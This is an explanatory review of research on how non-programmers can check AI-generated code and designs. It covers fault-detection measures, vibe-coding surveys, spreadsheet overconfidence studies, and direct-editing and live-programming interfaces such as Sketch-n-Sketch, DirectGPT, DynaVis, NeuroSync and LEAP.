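# Interfaces that help non-experts check AI-generated code and designs

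## Judging a program without reading its code

AI systems now write working computer programs for people who cannot program. These people describe what they want to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or to a service such as Replit or Lovable that turns descriptions into running apps, and get back software, a spreadsheet formula, a data analysis or a design. They then have to decide whether to use it or send it back. A trained programmer can decide partly by reading the source code. A *non-expert*, a person without the training to judge the output from its source, has to rely on what they can see in the finished product. Non-experts include every *non-programmer*, a person who cannot read code at all.

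*Checking* means deciding whether generated output does what the user wants. Researchers in human–computer interaction were studying this decision long before language models existed, because spreadsheet users already faced a version of it. Their techniques include letting people change the output directly, displaying a program's values while it runs, describing the code in plain language and asking the user to judge example cases. A *fault* is any place where the output differs from what the user wants or needs, whether or not they asked for it explicitly. For example, a booking form that accepts a date in the past is faulty even if the user never mentioned past dates.

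### Nine coins

In *Design opportunities for the psychology of programming after AI* (2025), Clayton Lewis, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, uses an example small enough to count every case. He imagines a maths teacher asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a web app that shows a 3×3 grid of coins, with buttons that flip all the coins in a row or column and a way to set up any starting arrangement. Students will try to turn nine heads into eight heads and a tail in the centre. Lewis needed several rounds of prompting to get a similar program from GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 Claude produced a working version from one prompt.

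The teacher has a program within a minute or so, but no idea whether to trust it. Lewis points out that if she had asked for an animated cat, she could judge it by looking at it. The coin program has to respond correctly to presses that nobody has made yet, and a mistake would do real damage to the lesson. The puzzle has no solution because flipping a row or column turns over either two coins or none in any 2×2 block, so a block that starts with an even number of tails always keeps an even number. A lone tail in the centre would leave the top-left block with one tail, an odd number. But if the program even once flips only two of the three coins in a row, this reasoning no longer holds, and a class could reach positions on the screen that real coins could never reach.

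The obvious check is to press the buttons and watch. Each of nine coins shows heads or tails, which gives 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. With six row and column buttons there are 512 × 6 = 3,072 combinations of an arrangement and a press. Suppose the program goes wrong in exactly one of them. If the teacher sets up a random arrangement and presses a random button, and does this 20 times, her chance of meeting the fault is

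1 − (3071/3072)²⁰ ≈ 0.65%.

She would need about 9,200 such presses for a 95% chance. Starting from all heads each time and only pressing buttons would be worse, because row and column flips can reach only 32 of the 512 arrangements from there. She would never find a fault in any of the other 480, but a student who used the set-up feature might quickly come across it by chance.

A fault in a single case is an extreme example. If the middle-row button failed whenever the centre coin showed tails, the fault would affect 256 of the 3,072 cases, and 20 random presses would have about an 82% chance of finding it. A button that never works would fail the first time it was pressed. Lewis also notes that certain sequences of presses might fail even though each button works alone. If the outcome can depend on the previous button as well as the current one, there are 18,432 cases. How much reassurance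 20 presses provide therefore depends on how the faults are spread, which the teacher does not know.

Professional testers get round some of this by reading the code and choosing tests that together run every part of it at least once, a standard they call coverage. A non-programmer cannot do that unaided. Claude tested a simpler version of the program for Lewis and added a coverage analysis when he asked for one. The report was hard for the intended reader to follow because it had a heading for "Boundary and Edge Case Tests" and mentioned "indices", and the coverage display used line labels that did not appear in the listing a user could see. Lewis thinks the teacher might well be able to simply trust the result for a coin puzzle, but he would want more for anything where scepticism is warranted.

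Lewis also tried to understand the code. Claude's first version stored the coins as a single list of true and false values, so its explanation relied on a formula for converting a row and column into a position on the list. After much prodding, Claude rewrote the program with a 3×3 grid of the letters H and T. When Lewis asked for simplicity in the opening prompt and added that he was not a programmer, Claude wrote more complicated code than the version he had reached through repeated complaints.

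### Knowing the right answer, and seeing whether you got it

Testing requires a way to know the right answer for a given case, which software engineers call an *oracle*. For the coin program, the oracle is the teacher's knowledge. She knows that the first row button should turn over the three coins in the top row and leave the other six alone, so she can check the result by glancing at the screen. Many requests lack such a convenient oracle. A shop owner who asks for average spending per customer across 40,000 sales has no idea what the number should be.

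An oracle drawn from the wording of the request can also mislead. Lewis once had an AI tool write a simulation in which each agent imitates the neighbour whose past actions most resemble its own. The results looked odd, and even with a programmer's knowledge he spent a long time looking for a mistake the tool had not made. He had told it to compare histories by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and so treats 1, 1, 1 as a perfect match for 9, 9, 9. The program would have passed any test based on his request. It was still faulty in the sense that matters here, because it did not do what he needed, and his only clue was a feeling that the output was off.

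A user who knows the right answer still has to find it on the screen. In 1985, Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman gave the name *gulf of evaluation* to the effort it takes to tell, from what a system shows, whether it did what the user wanted. The gulf is narrow for one press of one coin button but much wider for the whole program, because the screen shows one arrangement at a time and the teacher wants to know about all of them.

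Hutchins and his colleagues were trying to explain why *direct manipulation* interfaces felt easy to use. Ben Shneiderman had introduced the term in 1983 for interfaces in which the user acts on a visible object itself, with quick, small and reversible effects, instead of describing the change in words. When a user drags a file into a folder, for example, the effect appears at once on that object, so there is little left to evaluate. Programming is nearly the opposite. Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, quotes an influential definition that says a person is programming when they are "not directly manipulating observable things" but specifying behaviour for some future time. By that definition, the teacher who types a request for a coin app is programming, even though she never sees any code. She can use ordinary language, but she still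 has the programmer's problem that most of what she has specified has not happened yet.

### What people do when left to themselves

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* in February 2025 for a kind of programming where you "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in Engadget's *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?*). Some people now use it for any programming with AI help. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) keeps to the "pure" form, which means building software by prompting an AI and trying out the result, without reading the code. This is the useful sense for non-experts, because non-programmers have no other way to work, though professionals can choose.

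A missed fault would matter more in some projects than in others. An Engadget reporter's neighbour, a former veterinary technician, vibe coded an app to track her elderly cat's insulin shots. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, then tested it and had the bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with what she needed. The result is encouraging, but it is one person's experience and covers only the bugs she noticed. Vibe-coded web apps are also prone to what Vir and Zhang (2026), in *FlowCheck*, call silent failures, where the interface appears to work but information never gets where it should.

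*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among non-developers (people with no formal programming training), novices and professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code is often flawed and can look correct while behaving incorrectly, and running the code to see what happens was common in all three. About 45% of professionals reported that they always check generated code before using it, while non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to re-prompt instead of debugging, and to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code.

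Group membership no longer predicted checking once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had used these tools, how many hours a week they vibe coded and how much they coded without AI. People who spent more time coding without AI reported checking more often, but nearly half of the non-developers (46%) never coded without it. These are all self-reports, and a person who checks every time may still check badly, so the survey describes people's habits but doesn't show how many faults they find.

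An earlier review by the same team had gloomier findings. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) drew 132 accounts of how people handled quality from 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles. In 36% of the accounts people skipped checks, in 18% they trusted the code without question, and in 10% they handed the checking back to the AI. Another 29% described testing or editing by hand. But the team deliberately looked for sources that described this sort of behaviour. "Minimal or no testing" was one of the signs that qualified a source for inclusion, and the rules excluded experienced developers who supervised the AI closely. The review also mixes programmers with non-programmers. Its percentages describe written accounts of vibe coding and can't be used to estimate the share of users who never test.

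Direct observation is scarcer. In *TableTalk*'s (2025) user study, people built spreadsheets with an AI agent or with a baseline tool. They did very little testing or debugging with either one, and evaluators found formula errors in the finished spreadsheets from both. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had 100 university students in Zurich build small graphical web apps by prompting, without ever seeing the code. A member of the research team then graded the apps blind, feature by feature, and the average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confusion about the goal probably doesn't explain this score, since in 297 of 300 submissions the student had first tried every feature of a sample application. Students may have noticed some faults but failed to fix them by prompting, so the score doesn't measure how often they missed faults.

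These students had all passed an introductory computer science course, so they were better prepared than most non-programmers. Those who scored higher on a computer science test also tended to build better apps (a correlation of 0.39), and the correlation held when Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning ability. Since nobody could see any code, the knowledge must have helped in some other way. The researchers suggest that a computer science course may train people to break a problem into parts and specify behaviour clearly. *Vibe coding* (2025), an observational study, found that experienced developers also used their expertise constantly to evaluate code quickly, locate bugs and decide when to step in by hand. So a professional's success at vibe coding is weak evidence about how a beginner would fare.

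People who inherit a colleague's spreadsheet, like people checking AI-generated code, have to understand work they did not make. Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon (2021), in *Spreadsheet Comprehension*, watched 15 people try to do this. Participants often could not find the information they needed and went ahead on guesses, and 12 of the 15 eventually decided to ask the spreadsheet's author. Users of an AI system can at any time ask it about its work, but the answer comes from the same system that may have made a mistake.

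### Why confidence ratings will not do

Asking people how sure they are that their work is correct is not enough, because they can be badly overconfident. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had business students build a two-year income statement from a word problem, then asked each for the probability that they had made an error. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Students who worked in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of their spreadsheets had errors. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who among the solo workers thought they had been in the small minority with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

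Experience alone does not prevent errors or overconfidence. Panko recounts a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced spreadsheet users built three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors. All nine users made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident". Panko attributes this confidence to the feedback people get. Those who skip testing finish sooner and seldom hear about the errors they missed, while those who catch a few mistakes take this as proof that they are good at finding them. Telling students beforehand how many earlier students had failed at the same task helped only modestly.

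All of these people were judging spreadsheets they had built themselves, so the figures do not show how overconfident users of AI-written code are. But ratings of confidence and satisfaction have the same flaw when people judge AI-written code. A person who has missed a fault has no reason to feel less sure or less pleased than a person whose program is correct, so the ratings can be high in the cases an experimenter most needs to identify. An interface that makes everything look more polished could raise both ratings while leaving fault detection unchanged or making it worse.

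Speed and effort are also poor measures of whether people can spot errors. *GridBook*, by Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues, tested a system that lets people type spreadsheet formulas in natural language. In two lab studies with 20 data analysts, the system did not differ significantly from an ordinary spreadsheet in time or mental load, and it was significantly faster than a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. These are sensible measures for a formula-writing tool, but they don't show whether an analyst would notice a wrong formula.

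Some studies of non-programmers deliberately leave out checking. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) recruited 67 students with no programming experience to write prompts for a code-writing model, and told them whether the resulting code was right. They wanted to study prompt-writing, and reasoned that participants who misjudged the code would move on from a task without finishing it. That was a fair choice for their purpose, but it means that a study of non-programmers using AI-generated code may contain no evidence about whether they can spot a fault.

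### Measuring detection

To measure how well people detect faults, an experimenter starts with a set of outputs known to be correct or faulty, either because the experimenter planted the faults or because experts examined the outputs. Participants see a mix of correct and faulty outputs and accept or reject each without being told which are faulty. The *hit rate*, h, is the share of faulty outputs they reject, and the *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct outputs they reject. A low hit rate means *over-reliance*, the acceptance of faulty output, and a high false alarm rate means *under-reliance*, the failure to use correct output.

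Neither number is worth much alone. A participant who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. What a user presumably cares about is how much of the material they end up using is faulty, and that depends on the AI system as well. If p is the share of its outputs that contain a fault, then

faulty share of accepted outputs = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The top line counts faulty outputs that slip through, and the bottom line counts everything that the person accepts. Take 1,000 outputs of which 200 are faulty, so p = 20%:

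| Hit rate (h) | False alarm rate (f) | Faulty outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Faulty share of what is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no checking) | 0% | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 480 | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 160 | 20% |

An interface that raises the hit rate from 50% to 80%, with false alarms steady at 10%, cuts the faulty share from about 12% to about 5%. In the last row, the person rejects four in five faulty outputs but also four in five correct ones, so the accepted pile is exactly as bad as if nobody had checked. The same is true whenever h equals f, because the formula then reduces to p. A warning label that makes people suspicious of everything would produce this pattern, and the label would look like a success in a study that reported only hits.

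The formula treats every fault as equally serious and every decision as final, but in practice people send rejected work back for another attempt and tolerate some faults they have noticed. Sarkar cites research in which people who program for their own purposes knowingly used incorrect or incomplete code because it did part of the job, and fixed the rest by hand. These people noticed the faults but accepted the code anyway, so an experimenter who records only the final decision will underestimate the hit rate. Asking participants what they found wrong corrects this, and also identifies people who rejected a faulty program for a reason unrelated to its fault.

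## Editing generated output directly

People usually correct AI-generated work by typing another request. If the labels on a chart overlap, the user asks for smaller labels, waits and looks again. Some interfaces let the user act on the output directly, for example by dragging a shape to a new place or selecting a sentence and asking for a change to that sentence alone. There is fairly good evidence that this makes output easier to control, but much less evidence that it makes output easier to check.

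### From a drag to a new number

When a user edits generated output directly, the interface identifies the object they clicked and finds the part of the source that produced it, such as a number in the code or a stretch of text. It changes that part, redraws the result and keeps the old version so that the user can undo the edit. The link between object and source matters most for checking, because it determines what else the edit will change.

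Sketch-n-Sketch, which Chugh, Hempel and colleagues (2015), in *Programmatic and Direct Manipulation, Together at Last*, introduced, calculates this link. The user writes a program that draws a picture, then drags shapes in the picture, and the numbers in the program change to match. One example draws twelve boxes along a wave. The horizontal position of each box is

x = x₀ + i × sep,

where x₀ = 50 is the starting position, sep = 30 is the spacing and i counts the boxes from 0. The third box therefore sits at 50 + 2 × 30 = 110. As the program runs, Sketch-n-Sketch records how it arrived at each number. If the user drags the third box to 155, the record gives an equation to solve, 155 = x₀ + 2 × sep. Changing x₀ to 95 solves it, and so does changing sep to 52.5.

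| | 1st box | 2nd box | 3rd box | 12th box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drag | 50 | 80 | 110 | 380 |
| x₀ becomes 95 | 95 | 125 | 155 | 425 |
| sep becomes 52.5 | 50 | 102.5 | 155 | 627.5 |

Either change puts the box under the cursor in the same place, so the user has to look at the other boxes to see which change the system made. Two other solutions would change the number of boxes by altering constants in the library code that counts them. Sketch-n-Sketch rules these out by "freezing" every number in its library. It also changes only one number per equation. *Semi-Automated SVG Programming via Direct Manipulation* (2016) lists this restriction among the limitations its extended version inherited.

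Asking the user which number to change would interrupt the drag, so the system distributes the numbers among the boxes in advance. In this example, dragging the first or third box horizontally changes x₀, and dragging the second changes sep. The same drag from the same starting point always has the same effect, but few users would guess the rule. Such ambiguity is common, as Chugh and colleagues found when they counted 14,106 zones that a user might try to drag in 68 example programs. More than one change was possible for 59% of these zones.

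To make up for this, the interface highlights in advance the numbers that a drag will change, which helps someone who can read the code. A later version, described in *Bidirectional Evaluation with Direct Manipulation* (2018), previews a candidate change in both the code and the output when the developer hovers over it. A non-programmer could use the output preview, although the system is intended for programmers.

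### When a language model interprets the edit

Sketch-n-Sketch needs an equation, so it can't handle requests such as making a paragraph friendlier. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make the edits instead. For example, a user selects a word in a story and types "synonym". The interface sends the model the whole passage, with a blank where the word was, and a prompt to rewrite only the selected part. It then pastes the model's answer into the blank. The selected word pulses while the user waits. Afterwards, the interface highlights the new word and adds a "synonym" button that works on other words. Undo restores the version from before the command.

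The model can return a bad synonym, but it can't alter anything outside the selection, because the interface pastes in the result. But when the user refers to an object by dragging it into the request, as in "draw a black line from here to there", the model may change any part of the picture. The interface makes the objects mentioned in the request pulse, which Masson and colleagues acknowledge can mislead. For example, if someone asks for every circle except one to turn blue, the excepted circle pulses even though it should stay the same.

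Twelve people, all with experience of programming and of ChatGPT, edited literary text, JavaScript code and simple pictures with both DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT. Both interfaces used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average task took 56 seconds and 1.9 prompts with DirectGPT, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds and 3.7 prompts with the replica. Participants reached the three-minute limit in 8% of trials with DirectGPT and 35% with the replica. They also rated their DirectGPT results closer to the target, at 4.84 out of 5 compared with 3.89.

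The gain in closeness came from text and pictures. For code, the gain was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Participants said code was easy to refer to in words, and one described locations with phrases such as "the first inner loop". Non-programmers don't have this vocabulary, so they might benefit more from pointing, but they would also have less idea what to point at. Masson and colleagues say it is unclear whether less technical users would do as well.

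The study measured speed, effort and self-rated success, so its only evidence about checking comes from the interviews. Participants had read ChatGPT's rewritten text carefully because they doubted it had changed only what they had asked it to, and one called confirming this "basically impossible". DirectGPT makes that check unnecessary because if a user selects five words in a 253-word extract, the other 248 cannot change.

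Limiting an edit to one part of a program protects the rest of the source text, but not its behaviour. Suppose all six buttons in the maths teacher's coin app use the same code to turn a coin over. Editing only that code can change what every button does, even though every other line stays the same. A non-programmer who sees one small spot highlighted could easily conclude that the rest of the app still works.

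### Controls made on demand

DirectGPT ran on a model that is now several generations old, and later researchers have put the controls elsewhere. At about the same time as DirectGPT, Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues (2024) tried a different approach in *DynaVis*, a chart editor. When a user asks it to rotate the axis labels, it rotates them and adds a slider for the angle. Each generated control, or widget, consists of a visible part and a callback, a short piece of code that runs whenever the user moves the control.

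Once the language model has written the widget, the slider runs ordinary code, so the user can try several angles without the risk that the model will misinterpret a new request each time. But the model also wrote the callback, the function that runs when the slider moves, so the user has to trust another piece of generated code. DynaVis checks the callback's form, for example whether the function has the right name and whether its labels clash with those of another widget. These checks can't establish that a slider marked "label angle" changes only the angle. The user can partly check this by moving the slider and watching the chart. Widgets that filter the data also have a switch, so the user can turn a filter off and see what it was hiding.

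Vaithilingam and colleagues gave 24 people, most of whom worked with charts at least monthly, one set of edits to make with DynaVis and another set to make with a version of it that had typed commands and standard controls but no generated widgets. Two people failed a sub-task with DynaVis and seven failed one without it. The difference in time, 6 minutes 36 seconds with DynaVis and 7 minutes 22 seconds without it, was not statistically significant. With DynaVis, people typed 2.67 commands per task instead of 8.4, and used the generated widgets about 13 times. Participants tried more values when each attempt took so little effort.

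The failures are weaker evidence about the interface than their number implies. Eight of the nine occurred on the same sub-task, because the model (GPT-3.5 Turbo again) wrote dates in a format that the charting software rejected. It seemed to make this mistake less often when it wrote a widget. The ninth participant wanted to compare Microsoft with IBM instead of Apple, but the model left the old filter in place and added a new one that conflicted with it. Together the two filters would let only Microsoft's data through, and anybody looking for an IBM line would notice it was missing. A filter that dropped one month of data would be much harder to spot, and the study was not designed to test whether people would notice.

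*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), puts the controls in the prompt. A user types "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", then turns "funny" into a slider and "3" into a counter. The slider works by comparing how likely the model thinks each possible next word is with and without "funny" in the prompt:

log p(word at setting λ) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)].

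At λ = 0 the system ignores "funny", at λ = 1 it writes as it normally would, and the slider goes up to 3. If "glitter" has a 1% chance of coming next without "funny" and a 2% chance with it, setting the slider to 3 raises its weight to 1% × 2³ = 8%. The system then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

A similar comparison lets the user see what each control did. Clicking on "funny" highlights in green the words that the control made more likely and in red those it made less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested these highlights by moving the slider and checking whether each word's probability changed in the direction its colour indicated. It did for 81.4% of highlighted words, compared with 67.2% for words marked neutral.

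In the user study, 12 people who used AI tools for writing every day tried to reproduce target texts with the widgets and with ordinary prompting. Raters who did not know which method had produced a text scored it on four target preferences, such as tone and format. Texts made with widgets met 3.61 of the four on average, compared with 3.31 for ordinary prompting. These blind scores are better evidence of control than participants' own ratings. Participants also rated their understanding of cause and effect at 6.25 out of 7 with the widgets and 3.25 without, but nobody tested that understanding.

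The participants worked on emails and explanations, which they could read from beginning to end. Most people can tell whether an email is formal, but they can't see as easily whether a shop's website handles refunds correctly, and a slider for that would give them little to look at. The researchers suggest that their controls could help steer code generation, but haven't tested this. They also describe *PromptCanvas* (2025), a writing tool in which people assemble prompts from reusable pieces, and suggest combining their own widgets with DirectGPT's editing of the output. One participant wanted to select a passage and have the system suggest a control that would change it.

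### Editing the plan before the code exists

Non-programmers can find little to select in a page of code. Before any code exists, *NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user edit a diagram of what the program will do. The study began with the chat histories of six people who had used AI systems for coding in fields such as clinical medicine and economics. Their conversations averaged almost 16 rounds, and all six had received code that did not match what they meant.

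NeuroSync turns a request into a graph, with a box for each task and arrows for the order and dependencies. In one worked example, a journalism student asks for a program to collect media articles. The graph includes a content safety check she doesn't want and omits a step she does want, which is separating headings by level. She deletes the box for the check, adds one for the missing step and confirms the graph. The model writes the code only after she confirms, so she can correct both faults beforehand without reading any Python.

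A second, smaller model draws the graph, although Zhang and colleagues call it the code-writing model's "understanding". They trained the smaller model to predict, from the request alone, which tasks the finished code would contain. The code-writing model then receives the edited graph as text but may not follow it, so the code can be faulty even when the graph is correct. The researchers acknowledge that NeuroSync deals mainly with errors in the tasks and leaves errors in the code for the user to fix.

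The NeuroSync study is the closest in this group to a non-expert's situation. Its 12 participants were postgraduates from fields including art, linguistics and civil engineering, who rated their familiarity with coding at 2 out of 5 on average. Each built a program to collect the content of a web article and another to transcribe audio and pick out keywords, one with NeuroSync and the other with an ordinary chat interface that showed commented code. NeuroSync cut the average time from 23.8 to 13.9 minutes and the average number of requests to the model from 3.9 to 1.3. Participants also reported fewer mismatches between the code and what they had intended.

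The mismatch result is self-reported, and participants did not make the final check themselves. When they thought they had finished, a facilitator compared the result with a list of criteria and told them whether more work was needed. The number of times people declared a faulty program finished would have been a useful measure of checking, but Zhang and colleagues reported time, model requests and ratings. They also did not test a version in which people could see the graph but not edit it, because they thought the two belonged together. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from reading the plan. One participant said, "I just looked at the flow and knew what was going on", which could reflect real understanding or misplaced trust in a diagram that the code might not match.

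### What a direct action promises

In September 2026, Mishra argued in *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* that putting a model behind familiar gestures can mislead users about what will happen. A person who drags a file into a folder expects the file to go there, everything else to stay put, and undo to reverse the move. The gesture feels the same when a language model interprets it, but the model may not produce the same result twice. Fast feedback can make this harder to notice. Mishra lists four expectations that can fail and proposes a "friction" for each, a deliberate interruption or signal that makes the model's role visible. His examples come from data visualization.

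| Expectation | How a model can break it | Proposed friction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The same gesture has a different effect after the context or the model changes | Show a faint preview of the target and the operation before carrying it out |
| Locality | A small gesture sets off a change to the whole display | Outline everything the action will affect, and require a second confirmation if the effect is larger than the gesture suggests |
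| Reversibility | "Undo" generates something new instead of restoring the old version | Save exact versions, and give undo, replay and regenerate separate labels |
| Provenance (knowing where something came from) | A picture and a spoken summary from one model seem to confirm each other | Mark them as having a common source, and keep measured data separate from the model's inferences |

The extent of these problems depends on which editing steps use the model. DirectGPT keeps edits local when the user selects text, and its undo restores a saved version. In DynaVis, a model generates the slider, but moving the slider doesn't call the model again. In both systems, the user still can't predict what the model will initially write.

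An edit's effect can be hard to predict even without a probabilistic model. Sketch-n-Sketch has no such model, yet a user who drags the third box in a row has no obvious way to know whether the row will shift or spread out. If a shape takes its horizontal and vertical positions from the same number, a diagonal drag may not put the shape where the cursor is. In each case the user needs to see the effect before accepting it, so Mishra's preview would be useful with or without a model. With a model, the interface would have to generate the result first and then apply that exact result, because running the model again after the user confirmed might produce something that didn't match the preview.

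Every confirmation also takes time and attention. Mishra cites research in which making people stop and think reduced over-reliance on AI, and notes that people may dislike it. He would therefore add more friction where the model is uncertain, the consequences are serious or the action is hard to reverse, but his position paper leaves open how much to use. His proposals would mostly help people see what their own actions did, and would help less with existing faults in parts of the program they had not touched.

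### From steering to checking

Moving parts of a drawing can reveal faults in its program that aren't visible in the picture. Suppose an AI system wrote the program for the twelve boxes but set the third box's position to a fixed 110 instead of calculating it. The picture would be identical to the correct one, but when the user dragged the first box sideways, the third would stay where it was while the other eleven moved. Even someone who couldn't read code could see that something was wrong.

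The user finds this fault only by making a change that should have moved the third box, so recolouring the row would not reveal it. A slider lets the user test more cases. Sketch-n-Sketch has one that sets the number of boxes from 3 to 30. Sweeping through all 28 settings takes a few seconds and would expose a layout that broke at exactly 20 boxes. But adding a second 28-step slider makes 784 combinations, and moving each slider through its range while the other stays at its starting setting tests only 55 of them, or 7%. The teacher faced the same difficulty with her coins, and easier controls only let her work through the cases faster.

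Steering also requires knowing what is wrong. People select a word or move a box after noticing something they want to change, but in these experiments participants were mostly given the changes to make. DirectGPT's participants saw the passages to edit marked in yellow, or a picture to reproduce. DynaVis's participants had written instructions, such as setting the top of the chart's scale to 250. Participants using the prompt widgets had target texts to match, and NeuroSync's participants had the facilitator's help. None of the four studies measured hit rates or false alarm rates, so they can't show whether direct editing helps people find faults.

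Editing output directly could conceivably make non-experts worse at finding its faults. DirectGPT's participants could reasonably skip the close reading they gave ChatGPT's text, but they would miss more faults if they also read less carefully what the model had written inside the selection. To test this, an experimenter could give non-programmers a mix of correct and faulty apps, letting half the participants edit the apps directly and the other half only run them and type requests. Some faults should be in parts that the editing task leads people to touch and others in parts it does not. If those who edited directly found more faults only in the parts they touched, that would mean they were finding only the faults they happened to run into.

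## Showing a program's values as it runs

*Live programming* displays values from inside a program, as well as its normal output, and updates them as the code changes. Spreadsheets are a familiar, simple form of it, since they recalculate every dependent cell as soon as a user changes a number. A live display could let people watch how AI-generated code reaches its answer instead of working that out from the source. Researchers have tested live displays since the 1990s, almost always on people who could program, with mixed results.

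### When the feedback comes and what it contains

*A Perspective on the Evolution of Live Programming* (Tanimoto, 2013) ranks programming systems into six levels by how quickly they respond to a change. Tanimoto proposed the first four levels in 1990 and added two speculative ones in this paper.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays a description of the program that can't run | A flowchart used as documentation |
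| 2 | Runs the program when the user asks | A Run button |
| 3 | Re-runs the program after every edit | Spreadsheet recalculation |
| 4 | Keeps the program running and applies each edit to it | A game that someone changes during play |
| 5 | Predicts the next edit and runs the likely versions in advance | After code that opens a file, a version that also reads it |
| 6 | Infers what a larger piece of the program should do, and writes it | Code that reads a settings file and applies the settings |

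AI coding tools that now write a whole function from a one-line comment resemble level 6. But many of them still require the user to press Run, so they offer only level 2 to someone checking the result.

The scale covers only timing, so it doesn't specify what the system displays. McDirmid (2013) pointed out in *Usable Live Programming* that many live systems update only the final output and hide the intermediate results. For the maths teacher's coin app, such a system would show only the grid of coins she already has.

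Krämer, Kurz and colleagues (2014), in *How Live Coding Affects Developers' Coding Behavior*, built a JavaScript editor that sends the program to a server after each keypress. The server adds instructions that report each value as the program computes it, runs the altered program from the beginning and sends back the reports. The editor prints them beside the lines they came from, so a line that changes a variable has the new value next to it, and a condition has "true" or "false". If a line runs 50 times in a loop, the user picks which pass to look at. The whole cycle took well under a second.

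Constant re-running has drawbacks. This prototype ran code on real files and databases, so a half-finished edit could damage them. Restarting the program each time also makes the editor poorly suited to programs like the coin app, which does nothing until someone presses a button. A level 4 system avoids the restart, but can leave the running program in a state that makes no sense. Tanimoto's example is Scratch, a programming system popular with children. If a child deletes Pac-Man during a game and then undoes the deletion, the character may not work for the rest of that game. A non-expert could easily blame the game's code and reject a correct program.

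### A tie that the answer hides

LEAP is a Python editor that shows AI-written suggestions alongside the values their variables take as the code runs. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built it for *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) to find out whether those values help people judge the suggestions. In one task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string, such as a strand of DNA, and return the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie.

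Take the short strand TGAGTGCAG. It contains eight overlapping pairs: TG, GA, AG, GT, TG, GC, CA and AG. Both TG and AG occur twice, so the right answer is AG. Suppose the AI system writes a program that counts the pairs, then goes through them in order and replaces its best pair only when it meets a higher count. A live display would show values like these:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Count every pair | TG 2, GA 1, AG 2, GT 1, GC 1, CA 1 |
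| Consider TG | 2 is higher than 0: true. Best pair: TG |
| Consider GA | 1 is higher than 2: false. Best pair: TG |
| Consider AG | 2 is higher than 2: false. Best pair: TG |
| Consider GT, GC and CA | False each time. Best pair: TG |
| Return the answer | TG |

TG looks right, and a user who counted by hand might confirm that it occurs twice and that nothing occurs more often, yet still miss the fault. The first row of values shows the tie. If AG had come before TG in the strand, the same program would have returned the right answer by luck, but the counts would still have shown the tie.

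This works only if the user remembers the rule about ties and tries a strand that contains one, because each run covers only one case, as with the coins. With any other strand, every displayed value would be correct.

### Twelve planted faults

Wilcox, Atwood and colleagues (1997), in *Does Continuous Visual Feedback Aid Debugging in Direct-Manipulation Programming Systems?*, could find no earlier study of live feedback and debugging, so they ran one. The 29 participants, all students on a senior-level operating systems course, used Forms/3, a research language in which people write formulas in cells, much as in a spreadsheet. Each student had 15 minutes to debug each of two programs, one with live values and one without. Without live values, students had to press a button and wait 90 seconds to see any values, which vanished as soon as they changed a formula.

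One program, called LED, drew a number out of line segments, like a digital clock, and contained seven planted faults. Most people know what a 4 looks like on a digital clock, so they can spot a wrong one. The other program, Lock, contained five planted faults and used a formula similar to the quadratic formula to calculate two lock combinations from a social security number, with several intermediate cells. Students knew what the two final combinations should be, but they had no ready answer for the intermediate cells.

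| | Faults found, live | Faults found, not live | Faults corrected, live | Faults corrected, not live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 69.4% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| Lock | 94.7% | 82.9% | 70.7% | 58.6% |
| Both | 80.4% | 74.9% | 61.3% | 60.0% |

Live values made no significant difference overall, but they significantly increased the share of faults that students corrected in Lock. The small drop in LED could easily be due to chance. The figures for faults "found" need some caution, because Wilcox and colleagues counted a fault as found whenever a student changed the faulty formula, even if the change was wrong. Students made about twice as many changes with live values (an average of 17.3, compared with 8.4 without them), so they would have changed more faulty formulas by accident. The researchers also did not report how many correct formulas students changed, which would have given some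 idea of false alarms.

Rein, Ramson and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* that live values helped with Lock but not LED because LED was the simpler task. Each wrong line segment in LED appeared next to the cell that produced it, so students could check one cell at a time. In Lock, they had to trace a wrong result back through several calculations. This is a reasonable guess, but the programs also differed in subject and in their faults. Wilcox and colleagues suspected that the type of fault mattered, though they gave no results for individual types.

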